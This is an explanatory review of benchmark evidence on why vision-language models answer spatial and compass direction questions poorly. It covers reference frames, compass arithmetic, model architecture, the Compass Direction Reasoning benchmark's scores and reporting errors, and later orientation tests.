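# Why vision-language models get spatial and compass directions wrong: benchmark evidence and explanations

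## Reference frames, compass arithmetic and how the models answer

Vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text, name the objects in a simple picture almost without error. They are much less reliable about direction, such as which way an arrow points or on which side of a chair a lamp stands. They do worse still when the question states which way is north and asks for a compass direction. *Do Multimodal Language Models Really Understand Direction?* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Compass Direction Reasoning benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to test this. Its pictures show little more than arrows, pointing fingers, everyday icons, letters and numbers.

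### Three reference frames

A reference frame is the set of axes someone uses to state a direction. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, illustrate the choice of frame with a car, a ball and a woman looking on. The ball is on the far side of the car from the camera, so from the camera's position it is behind the car. The car faces the left edge of the picture, so its right side faces away from the camera, and in the car's own frame the ball is to the right. The woman faces the right edge, so for her the ball is to the left of the car. A compass gives a fourth answer, which depends on the direction the camera faces. The ball is north of the car if the camera looks north and east of it if the camera looks east, although the picture is the same.

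The linguist Stephen Levinson set out the standard classification in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996), which found that languages use three frames to locate one thing relative to another. An intrinsic frame takes its axes from the object itself, as in "at the front of the truck". A relative frame takes them from a viewer. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, such as north and south, that hold wherever the viewer stands. Plainer names are object frame, camera frame and world frame, though the viewer in a relative frame can also be someone other than the camera, such as a person in the image. Researchers who build training data for vision-language models tend to call the frames object-centric, egocentric and world-centric, as in *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026).

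| Frame | Levinson's term | What fixes the axes | Where the ball is | Still true if the viewer walks round? | Still true if the car turns on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | relative | the viewer, or the edges of the picture | behind the car | no | yes |
| Object | intrinsic | the car's own front and sides | to the right of the car | yes | no |
| World | absolute | bearings outside viewer and objects | north of the car, if the camera looks north | yes | yes |

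If someone rotates the car and the ball together as one block, only the object-frame description still holds.

People favor different reference frames. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, have no phrase for "to the left of the tree" from the viewer's perspective. Their word for downhill has come to mean roughly north, and they may ask for the "uphill" cup on a table. Levinson describes an experiment in which people memorized a line of toy animals on one table, turned 180 degrees, and rebuilt the line on another table. He reports that 95% of the Dutch participants kept the animals heading the same way relative to their own bodies in at least four of five trials, while 75% of the Tzeltal speakers kept them heading the same way by the compass.

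Levinson also explains why nobody can convert an answer from one frame to another without extra information. A bottle may be at the front of a chair, to the viewer's right and north of the chair at once. "In front of the chair" alone does not determine "right", which depends on where the viewer stands, or "north", which depends on a bearing. An ordinary picture contains no bearing, so a fair compass question has to state a reference direction in words, such as "upward is west" or "the nose points south".

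Everyday requests are difficult because their reference frame can be ambiguous. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, give the instruction "Find the plant right of the sofa" for a sofa that faces the observer. The sofa's right is the observer's left, so the instruction picks out one plant in the camera frame and another in the object frame, and a robot could go to the wrong one. Lee and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fall back on the camera frame. They left the compass out of their study because it introduces little ambiguity of this sort. "North of the car" has only one meaning, so the difficulty of a compass question is in working out the answer.

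Yin and colleagues use two of Levinson's terms, "absolute" and "relative", differently from him. Their "absolute" direction is the way a single object points, and their "relative" direction is the way one object lies from another. It is safer to speak of absolute orientation questions ("which way does the car point?") and relative orientation questions ("where is the flower from the aircraft?"). Either kind can ask for an image direction (up, down, left, right or a diagonal on the picture) or a compass direction. In Levinson's terms, all the compass questions belong to the world frame, including those that begin "if the nose of the aircraft is pointing South". That condition only establishes how compass directions map onto the picture, though the mention of the nose may make these look like object-frame questions. An object-frame answer would be "ahead of the aircraft and to its left", whereas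 the benchmark's expected answer is "southeast".

### The arithmetic of a compass question

Every compass question in the benchmark comes down to one short sum. Number the image directions clockwise from up, 0 to 7, and the compass directions clockwise from north, 0 to 7. Let *t* be the image direction of the target, *r* the image direction of the reference, and *c* the compass label that the question gives to the reference. Then

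answer = (*t* − *r* + *c*) mod 8,

where "mod 8" means adding or subtracting 8 until the result falls between 0 and 7. The difference *t* − *r* counts the eighth-turns clockwise from the reference to the target, and *c* is the point on the compass from which the count starts. In an absolute orientation question *t* is the direction in which the object points. In a relative orientation question it is the direction in which the target lies.

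Yin and colleagues work through a question about a pointing finger with a person above it. The finger points down, the question calls that direction northeast, and the task is to say where the person is from the finger. Down is 4, northeast is 1 and the top of the picture is 0, so the sum is 0 − 4 + 1 = −3. Adding 8 gives 5, which is southwest. The same offset relabels the whole picture:

| Number | Image direction | Compass direction with north at the top | Compass direction in the finger picture |
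|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up | north | southwest |
| 1 | upper right | northeast | west |
| 2 | right | east | northwest |
| 3 | lower right | southeast | north |
| 4 | down | south | northeast |
| 5 | lower left | southwest | east |
| 6 | left | west | southeast |
| 7 | upper left | northwest | south |

In the finger question, the person is directly opposite the fingertip, so the answer is southwest, the opposite of northeast, even for someone who counts anticlockwise by mistake. If the person were on the left of the picture, the correct sum would be 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, southeast, while counting the wrong way would give 4 − 6 + 1 = −1, which wraps around to 7, northwest. Counting the wrong way gives the right answer only when the target lies in the same direction as the reference or exactly opposite, which is two of the eight positions.

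Another shortcut is to ignore the stated reference direction and assume that north is at the top, as on most maps. The answer is then *t*, which is right only when *c* equals *r*. If the test's writers spread the offsets evenly, that happens once in eight questions. A model that located every object perfectly but ignored the frame would therefore score the same as one that guessed at random, and only its pattern of wrong answers would distinguish the two.

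The wording of the question also determines how much the model must read from the image. In one of the number questions, upward is east and the number 20 lies to the lower right of the number 64. The question gives the reference direction, so *r* is 0 and the model only has to read *t* from the image. The answer is 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, southwest. In the aircraft question, the model must read both the direction of the nose and the position of the flower. The nose points up, which the question calls south, and the flower is at the upper left, so the sum is 7 − 0 + 4 = 11, which wraps around to 3, southeast. An error of one place in either reading moves the answer by one place.

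### From picture to answer

Most current vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model through a layer often called a projector (*LRCP*, 2026). LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its numbers are public. Liu, Li and colleagues built this open model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), and Yin and colleagues both tested and retrained it.

The image encoder cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The compass benchmark's pictures have a three-by-three grid with at most one symbol in each cell, so a cell covers about eight by eight patches. An arrow that size has plenty of pixels to show which way it points, so poor resolution is an unlikely cause of wrong answers.

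The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's place in the grid. It then updates all the lists together, so that each also reflects the rest of the picture. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the results visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 of them, each with 1,024 numbers. The connecting layer converts each token into the format that the language model uses for words, which has 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The first LLaVA model did this with a single matrix, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Liu and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results.

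The tokens then enter the language model as one sequence. If the rows are laid end to end, patches that are side by side stay neighbors, but a patch and the one directly below it end up 24 places apart. Anything the language model recovers about up and down must come from the place codes and from what it learned in training about token order.

Newer models keep this layout but compress more. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token and also feeds the output of several encoder layers into the language model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 starts from a larger image, 896 by 896 pixels, and averages its 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, or 16 patches per token.

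The image encoder is usually pretrained. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Their contrastive method encodes each picture and each caption in a batch of *N* pairs as one list of numbers, scores the similarity of all *N* × *N* combinations, and adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the *N* true pairs and lower those of the *N*² − *N* false ones. They used batches of 32,768, so each picture was scored against 32,767 false captions as well as its own. This training rewards any feature that helps tell captions apart. A caption such as "a hand with a pointing finger" fits a hand that points left as well as one that points right. Unless captions mention the direction, the training does little to make the encoder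 record it, though it doesn't push the encoder to erase it either. LLaVA's language model also receives a separate list for each patch of the picture instead of the single list used in CLIP's training, and the patch lists may hold details that the single list lacks.

Encoders trained with text are still the usual choice. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) reports that DINOv3, a purely visual encoder, learned slowly once it was joined to a language model, and concludes that an encoder needs alignment with language for efficient training. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares combinations of encoders and language models, and the nine top-ranked ones all use versions of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder trained with text. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that its training recipe greatly improves localization,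 the ability to find where something is in a picture. That gain may not carry over to orientation, because finding an arrow is a different task from telling which way it points.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question together. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from the picture, the question and everything it has written so far. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on multiple-choice questions with the instruction to answer directly with the option's letter. In that format the first token is the answer, so the model has to find *t* and *r*, take *c* from the question and complete the sum before it writes anything. With a chain of thought, meaning written intermediate steps, the model can first write that the left side of the picture is southeast and then use that to work out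 the answer.

The readout is the step that turns the model's internal numbers into a letter. A wrong letter gets the same score whether the encoder lost the direction, the language model miscounted, or the readout failed to use a direction the model did represent.

### Rule-built pictures, balanced answers and chance

To measure direction alone, researchers use synthetic benchmarks instead of photographs. A program generates or assembles the images by rule, so the right answer is known exactly. Yin and colleagues fill a grid on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels with letters, numbers or icons. For letters and numbers, the program records each position. For icons, people first mark by hand which way the central symbol points. Lee and colleagues render three-dimensional scenes and move a ball around another object in steps of 10 degrees, which gives 36 pictures per circuit. They can change the colors,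 sizes or camera position while the correct answer stays the same.

Plain pictures also remove other explanations for a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues ask the models to name the symbols as well, to check that they can recognize them. Their flat grids also avoid words like "behind", which follow different conventions in different languages. English speakers call the far side of a tree "behind" it, while the corresponding Hausa expression means "in front". Up and left on a flat picture need no such convention. However, these tests are less like ordinary use. A model that fails on icons may have other cues to rely on in a street scene, such as road markings or the way traffic faces.

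Balancing the correct answers in a yes-or-no test keeps a model from scoring well by habitually giving the same answer. Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to such questions. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a ball counts as "in front" when it is less than 90 degrees from the exact front, as it is in 17 of the 36 positions. A program that always answers "yes" would therefore score 47.2%. Three of the nine models scored exactly that on both sets of scenes when the question specified the camera's viewpoint, which suggests that they answered "yes" regardless of the picture.

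In the compass benchmark, each of the eight directions is the correct answer equally often. The printed compass questions also list the options in the same order each time, with east as A and southwest as H, so a model that always picks the same letter always picks the same direction. It would score 12.5%, the same as random guessing. The test set for compass questions with icons has 4,000 items, so a model that guessed at random would score within about one percentage point of 12.5% in 19 attempts out of 20. A score of 12% or 13% is therefore consistent with guessing. A score of 20% is clearly above chance but does not necessarily reflect correct reasoning, because a model that always counted round the compass in the wrong direction would score about 25% if the targets were evenly spread.

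## The Compass Direction Reasoning benchmark and its results

Yin and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology released the benchmark in December 2024. The reference list of *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a five-page paper at ICASSP 2025, a signal-processing conference. The paper has little room to describe its method and leaves out some details that affect how to read the scores.

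Earlier image datasets mainly tested where objects lie relative to one another within the image. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that can answer such questions can also convert the answers into compass directions. They treat image direction as the foundation for compass direction, so their questions build on one another. A model first identifies an object, then gives the direction it points in the image, then converts that to a compass direction. The benchmark repeats the last two steps with two objects.

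### Pictures and questions

For a letter picture, the program picks one cell of the three-by-three grid for a central letter and fills the cells around it with other letters. It never repeats a letter and may leave cells empty. Number pictures are made the same way. Icon pictures use icons from Iconfont, an online icon library. An icon with an obvious direction is in the middle, surrounded by icons of things such as people and flowers.

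Yin and colleagues illustrate seven types of question. In the last column below, *t*, *r* and *c* are the target, reference and compass label from the compass sum.

| Benchmark's name | Example, in short | Correct answer | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classification | Is this a finger, an arrow, a car or a plane? | car | the kind of object |
| Spatial direction reasoning | Which way does the car point? | up | *t* |
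| Compass direction reasoning | Which way does the car point if the top of the picture is west? | west | *t* + *c* |
| Relative spatial reasoning | Where is the flower from the aircraft? | upper left | *t* |
| Relative compass reasoning (icon) | Where is the flower from the aircraft if the nose points south? | southeast | *t* − *r* + *c* |
| Relative compass reasoning (letter) | Where is Q from P if up is west? | southeast | *t* + *c* |
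| Relative compass reasoning (number) | Where is 20 from 64 if up is east? | southwest | *t* + *c* |

Of the four compass types, only the icon version with two objects needs a second reading from the image. The other three use the shorter sum *t* + *c*.

The naming question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, while every direction question has eight options. In every question, the model is told to select the most appropriate option, which invites a reply of just a letter. Yin and colleagues wrote four phrasings of the relative compass questions to test whether models cope with a change of wording, but they publish a single score for each kind of picture, so the effect of the wording is unknown. In one phrasing of the number question, the model is mistakenly told to suppose that "all the letters" lie on a coordinate system, although the picture contains only numbers. This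 error probably had little effect, since the models' average scores on the number and letter versions differ by only about one point.

The letter set has 12,495 training pictures and 1,275 test pictures. The number set has 1,275 pictures, all for testing. The icon set has 1,580 single icons and 9,144 combined pictures. The benchmark has far more questions than pictures because one picture can be used for questions about several pairs of objects and several stated directions.

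| Questions | For training | For testing |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, image directions | 50,176 | 4,080 |
| Letters, compass directions | 50,176 | 4,080 |
| Numbers, compass directions | none | 5,120 |
| Icons, compass directions | 71,552 | 4,000 |

Yin and colleagues give no test sizes for the other direction questions, including all those about a single icon in image terms. They also don't report how often each compass label appears as the stated reference direction. If north was often at the top, a model that ignored the stated direction would score higher.

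### Six models from 2023 and 2024

The researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion and 13 billion parameters), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and a version of Google's Gemini 1.5. They tested the models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero so that each model gave its most probable answer.

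All six models are now old. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on July 21, 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, which lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the current models. Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models on September 29, 2025. OpenAI will switch off GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the test on any of the four commercial models through their developers' own services. The two LLaVA models remain available because their developers published the weights.

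The easier half of the benchmark is now the most out of date. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), four of five small open models scored between 96% and 100% on synthetic pictures that tested left, right, above and below. The fifth, Pixtral-12B, scored between 55% and 63%. That test used four directions and no compass, so it doesn't measure performance on the harder questions. Orientation also remains difficult for models. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) tested 24 newer models on how objects face and turn, and the best answered 54.2% of the broad, categorical questions correctly.

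### The scores

The table gives all the zero-shot scores in percent. Tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest by the six models' average score, which was calculated here from the published scores.

| Task | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, letters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.57 | 100 | 99.9 |
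| Naming, numbers | 99.89 | 99.89 | 100 | 99.00 | 98.89 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Naming, icons | 97.72 | 99.47 | 87.00 | 70.50 | 94.91 | 98.95 | 91.4 |
| Absolute orientation, image terms, icons | 14.08 | 25.72 | 37.00 | 33.96 | 61.42 | 62.64 | 39.1 |
| Absolute orientation, compass terms, icons | 12.42 | 22.73 | 37.14 | 35.61 | 51.00 | 52.99 | 35.3 |
| Relative orientation, image terms, letters | 15.20 | 22.89 | 23.31 | 48.53 | 36.35 | 52.48 | 33.1 |
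| Relative orientation, image terms, numbers | 16.99 | 23.61 | 26.84 | 48.37 | 38.83 | 43.42 | 33.0 |
| Relative orientation, image terms, icons | 27.27 | 27.79 | 16.30 | 14.90 | 45.30 | 64.80 | 32.7 |
| Relative orientation, compass terms, icons | 11.90 | 13.41 | 20.26 | 19.46 | 18.65 | 17.04 | 16.8 |
| Relative orientation, compass terms, letters | 13.04 | 13.95 | 14.97 | 19.90 | 15.27 | 21.35 | 16.4 |
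| Relative orientation, compass terms, numbers | 13.54 | 11.82 | 13.50 | 18.80 | 16.78 | 17.74 | 15.4 |

Every model named letters and numbers almost perfectly. Icons were harder, and Claude 3 Sonnet misnamed about three in ten. Yin and colleagues conclude that recognition does not hold back the models' direction reasoning. That conclusion is fair for the two LLaVA models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini, which named about 95% of the icons or more, but it is less certain for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the Claude 3 period, Anthropic warned that images under 200 pixels on any edge could reduce performance, and the benchmark's images are exactly at that limit. Image size alone can't explain the errors, though, because Claude 3 Sonnet named every letter correctly in images of the same size.

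Models scored much lower, from 14.08% to 62.64%, when asked which way a single icon points in image terms, such as whether a car points up or left. LLaVA-7B was barely above the 12.5% expected from random guessing. When the question asked for a compass direction instead, scores ranged from 12.42% to 52.99%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini each dropped about ten points, while both Claude models did very slightly better.

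When questions asked for the image direction between two objects, scores ranged from 14.90% to 64.80%. Yin and colleagues write that performance falls sharply when a question concerns the relation between objects, for both image and compass directions. But on the icon images, half of the models scored higher on where one icon lies from another than on which way a single icon points. Gemini rose from 62.64% to 64.80%, LLaVA-13B from 25.72% to 27.79%, and LLaVA-7B from 14.08% to 27.27%.

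Accuracy fell sharply when a question combined two objects with a compass relabelling. Gemini fell from 64.80% to 17.04%, and GPT-4o mini from 45.30% to 18.65%. For icons, average accuracy was 39.1% with one object in image terms. The compass relabelling alone lowered it by about 4 points, and the second object alone by about 6. Together they lowered it to 16.8%, compared with about 29% if the two effects had simply added up.

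The Claude models are an exception on icons. Their accuracy dropped when a second icon was added, before the question mentioned the compass, from 37.00% to 16.30% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 33.96% to 14.90% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both then scored a few points higher on the compass version of the two-icon question than on the image version. Sonnet did better with other symbols, placing 48.53% of letters and 48.37% of numbers correctly in image terms, but those scores fell to 19.90% and 18.80% on the compass version. Sonnet therefore shows the same fall as Gemini on the symbols it could locate in the image.

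Letters and numbers make a cleaner comparison than icons because the compass version adds only the constant *c* to the image version. A model that has found Q at the lower left of P only needs to shift that answer by a fixed number of places. The single-icon compass question requires the same shift, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini managed it most of the time. Gemini's compass score for one icon was 85% of its image score (52.99 against 62.64). If the shift had succeeded as often with letters, Gemini would have scored about 44% on the compass version, but it scored 21.35%. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives about 30%, but it scored 15.27%.

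This estimate is rough because it assumes that a wrong reading never leads to a right answer. It also compares icons with letters, so differences in the pictures or phrasing may account for part of the gap. If north was often at the top in the single-icon test, that would also inflate the 85%. Even so, arithmetic cannot be the whole difficulty, because the models do the same sum much better in one set of questions than in another. Yin and colleagues offer two explanations, that relations between objects demand more abstraction than the models can handle and that the training data may have included too few such cases.

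The paper also describes most models as "performing no better than random guessing" on the relative compass questions. That is accurate for the two LLaVA models, whose six scores lie between 11.82% and 13.95%, but it slightly understates the commercial models. Eleven of their twelve scores are more than two points above the 12.5% expected from guessing, which is unlikely to be luck with several thousand questions in each test. The difference is small in practice, since even the best commercial score, 21.35%, means that nearly four in five answers were wrong.

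### Errors and gaps in the reporting

The paper's text and its results table do not match in several places. In the discussion of single icons, Yin and colleagues give 62.64% as the best accuracy on compass questions, but that is Gemini's score in image terms, and the best compass score is 52.99%. For the relative compass questions, the text gives 11.98% for LLaVA-7B and 11.7% for LLaVA-13B, but neither number appears in the table under any kind of picture. The relative compass scores in the table range from 11.82% to 21.35%, so the text's 11.7% is below the lowest of them. The paper also gives 11.90% as LLaVA-7B's score before retraining on the benchmark's own data in one place and after retraining in another. These errors do not change the overall picture, because all the disputed relative compass figures are close to chance.

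It is unclear which Gemini 1.5 model the researchers tested. The list of tested models includes "Gemini-1.5pro-flash", while the table has Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had no combined model. It listed Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash separately, and Flash was the smaller and cheaper one. The difference matters because the tested model has the highest score in five of the eight direction tests. If it was Flash, the benchmark included no full-size Google model.

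The number of questions used for the icon scores is also in doubt. With 4,000 questions, each correct answer adds 0.025 percentage points, so a model can score 13.40% or 13.43% but not LLaVA-13B's published 13.41%. The scores of 20.26%, 19.46% and 17.04% are also impossible. Rounding slips could produce misses this small, but they seem unlikely because eleven of the twelve letter scores fit the stated 4,080 questions exactly. Only two of the six icon scores fit 4,000, about as many as would fit by chance. The researchers may have used a different number of icon questions or dropped replies that named no option. They don't explain how they counted such replies, which would affect the score of any model that often failed to pick a letter.

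Yin and colleagues compare the models with a human score of 100%, but they report no human test. A careful person with a pencil could presumably answer every question, since each has one correct answer. People working quickly would probably make mistakes, especially when the question puts north in an unusual position. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* cites research in which people using a map made more errors when its orientation did not match their forward view. The true human score is probably below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the models' scores.

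The scores have no error bars, which was normal at the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes error bars as "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests of language models. Readers can estimate them from the test sizes. A score near 20% on 4,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points in either direction. Claude 3 Haiku's lead over Claude 3 Sonnet on the relative compass icons, 20.26% against 19.46%, is within that margin and does not show which model is better. The large falls, such as Gemini's from 64.80% to 17.04%, are far outside it.

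These margins are also too narrow because the questions are not independent. The 5,120 number questions share 1,275 pictures, about four questions to a picture, and a model that misreads a picture is likely to miss several of its questions. Yin and colleagues could have avoided much of this uncertainty by publishing the models' answers, which would also have let readers look for a pattern in the errors of the models that scored near 12.5%.

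## Later tests of orientation and compass direction

The compass benchmark used small, plain pictures and models from 2023 and 2024, so its low scores might reflect the pictures or the age of the models. Researchers have since tested related skills on photographs, rendered scenes, game screenshots and printed maps, with models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Only a few of these tests use compass directions. Most use ordinary words such as "left" or "toward the camera", so they help show how much of the difficulty exists even without compass directions.

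### Which way up a picture is

The simplest task is to identify how far a whole picture has been rotated. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) rotated photographs anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked models to choose the rotation from those four options. It has a main set of 300 photographs and a smaller set of 50 for testing the more expensive models. Some pictures, such as a tabletop seen from above, look much the same whichever way up they are, so one person removed pictures with too few clues to their orientation. Three other people took the test on the doubtful ones.

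Those three people were right 97% to 99% of the time on the small set. Niu and colleagues dropped any picture that two or more of the three got wrong, which raises the human score, but the three saw only doubtful pictures, which lowers it.

The table gives percentage scores on the small set for models that were not told to reason step by step. The last column averages the four published scores.

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
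|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 | 70.3 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 | 64.5 |

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized every upright picture and most of the upside-down ones, but they failed on the quarter turns. GPT-5 scored 41% and 59% on the two quarter turns, an average of 50%. A model that could tell a picture was on its side but guessed which side would also average about 50%.

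In a separate test, Niu and colleagues used only quarter-turned pictures from the main set and asked whether each had turned clockwise or anticlockwise. GPT-4o answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned anticlockwise and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so it got 289 of 600 right, or 48%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 293 right. GPT-5 did better on this two-way question but remained unreliable on the four-way one, so confusion between clockwise and anticlockwise can't be the whole explanation.

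Working out a compass direction depends on the same distinction. Counting the wrong way around the compass gives a wrong answer except at 0 or 180 degrees from the reference. The rotation scores show a similar split, with good results at those two angles and coin-flip accuracy at the sideways positions between them. The two patterns may have different causes, because a model could recognize an upside-down photograph from cues such as upside-down people. Still, the models confused the two sideways positions on a question with no compass words.

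Niu and colleagues also found a partial workaround. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked the model about each copy. They then subtracted the extra turn from each answer and took the most common result. Whatever the original orientation, one copy is always upright and another is upside down, so a model that reads those two correctly gives two votes for the right answer. If it calls both sideways copies "90 degrees", one of those answers is also right and the vote is three to one. If it mistakes each sideways copy for the other, both wrong votes go to the opposite orientation and the vote is tied.

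GPT-4o tends to answer "90 degrees". Voting raised its average on the small set from 64.5% to 85%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 42.5% to 53.5%. The method takes four model calls per picture and works only if the user knows the possible turns in advance. Real photographs can tilt by any angle, and models did worse when the researchers offered a finer choice of angles.

### Which way an object points

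Tasnim and colleagues built a much larger test, called DORI, about how objects face and turn. It has 33,656 multiple-choice questions on 13,652 images from 14 existing collections, and 37% of the images are natural photographs. The questions cover four skills:

- judging how an object faces the camera
- working out a turn, such as the shortest one that would make a chair face the camera
- comparing the directions of two objects, or of one object in two pictures
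- judging whether an object is in its normal position

Each skill has coarse and fine questions. A coarse question might ask whether a car faces toward or away from the camera, and a fine one might ask for the car's angle to the camera.

To rule out misunderstandings, the researchers drew boxes round the objects, defined their terms, listed the steps of the analysis and gave examples. They also let models answer "Cannot be determined", which is the right answer for a ball. When they removed this help in a test of eight models, most did much worse. The same models would therefore probably score lower on casually worded questions than they did in DORI's main results.

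An expanded version of the study covers 26 models, up from 24, and the best coarse score rises from 54.2% to 64.2%. The best fine score is 42.9%, from GPT-5-mini, compared with 16.5% for random guessing. Fine scores depend on how close an angle must be to count as correct, but a more lenient rule left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. Tasnim and colleagues conclude that many of the errors are large.

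Fourteen experts took a shortened test of 700 questions with three options each: the right answer, "Cannot be determined" and one wrong answer. They scored up to 98%, and the best commercial model scored about 17 points below them. These scores are not comparable with the 64.2%, because fewer options make guessing easier.

Models did markedly better on simulated images than on natural ones, which weakens the suspicion that the compass benchmark's plain artificial pictures make models look worse than they are. Models also did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers. Tasnim and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on cues such as faces instead of geometry, but part of the difference may be that containers often have no obvious front.

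In *LRR-Bench*, Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025) showed models screenshots of a single sheep in the video game Minecraft and asked yes-or-no questions about which way it was heading. Their prompts described the sheep as a block with a white head so that a model could tell which end was the front. Each task has 200 questions, half with the answer "yes". Kong and colleagues rescale the results so that an accuracy of 50% or less counts as 0 and a perfect result counts as 100.

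Ten volunteers scored 100 on the sheep's heading. The highest score by any of the 24 models was 13, even after the researchers removed every other object from the picture. That score corresponds to 113 right answers out of 200, and guessing would give between 86 and 114 right answers 95% of the time, so even the best result could be luck. Difficulty recognizing the game's graphics is an unlikely reason, because the models identified Minecraft objects in 96% to 100% of cases. The models could also locate objects. When asked whether an object was in a given corner or the center of a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for people.

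### Several objects and movement

Kong and colleagues then tested combinations of these simple judgments. In one task, the model sees three screenshots of a moving sheep and must say whether the sheep moves in the direction its head points. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 95% for people. In another, the camera moves between shots and the model must check a list of the camera's movements. The best model scored 58% and people 92.5%. Both tasks are hard to do without knowing which way something faces, so the low scores are unsurprising given the results for a single sheep.

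In *Spatial457*, Wang, Ma and colleagues separated the difficulties more gradually, with seven types of question that add one demand at a time. They rendered 1,000 scenes with vehicles such as buses, planes and bicycles against realistic backgrounds. They used rendered scenes instead of real photographs because more than 70% of objects in two well-known photo collections face one predominant direction, so a model could score well by always naming it. The table lists their results in percent, with the best of the eight general-purpose models they tested.

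| Question type | Random guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object's color, shape or size | 33.1 | 74.5 (GPT-4o) | 90.0 |
| Comparing or counting several objects | 32.8 | 62.9 (GPT-4o) | 86.8 |
| Left, right, front or back from the camera | 33.5 | 57.4 (InternVL2-8B) | 85.0 |
| Which object hides another | 22.0 | 48.4 (GPT-4o) | 82.8 |
| Which way objects face | 19.0 | 43.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 85.0 |
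| Whether a moving object would hit another | 21.0 | 41.2 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 81.8 |
| Left, right, front or back from an object's own side | 19.4 | 39.4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 79.9 |

From the easiest question type to the hardest, the human score falls by 10 points and the best model score by 35. Some of the errors have nothing to do with direction, since the best model missed a quarter of the questions about a single object's appearance. People missed a tenth of those questions, so the scenes are evidently hard for them too.

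The questions in the last row need the object frame. To find what is on the right of a wagon, a model must know which way the wagon faces and then place the other objects around it. In the notation of the compass sum, it must find *t* − *r*, which the compass benchmark's icon questions also require before any relabelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only about four points lower on the object-frame questions than on the questions about facing. But in the compass benchmark, Gemini's score on pairs of icons fell almost to chance once the questions used compass terms. This suggests that the subtraction alone does not bring a model down to chance. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues ask for the color, shape or number of the objects found, and a model can sometimes get that right after picking the wrong object.

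GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also chose "front" more often than any other direction, although Wang and colleagues had spread the true directions evenly. The researchers measured this imbalance by dividing the standard deviation of the answer frequencies by their average, which gives zero for perfectly even answers. For direction, GPT-4o scored 0.752 and people scored 0.126.

The researchers repeated the questions about which way objects face on photographs of indoor scenes, with a red box round each object. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40.5% and people scored 92.6%, so the weakness isn't a side effect of computer-generated scenes. The rendered pictures also contain the information needed to answer, because PO3D-VQA, a specialist system that Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 separate images, scored 81.4% on the questions about facing and 71.1% on those asked from an object's point of view. Its parts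 learn to estimate position and direction as separate tasks, so its scores indicate what the pictures contain but aren't a fair comparison with a general model.

### Compass terms in photographs and maps

Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, wrote 1,400 questions about cluttered everyday photographs. One of the 30 question types concerns compass direction, such as which way a front door faces. Answering that requires cues about the orientation of the whole scene. They asked every question twice, once with four options and once with none, so that the model had to write its own answer.

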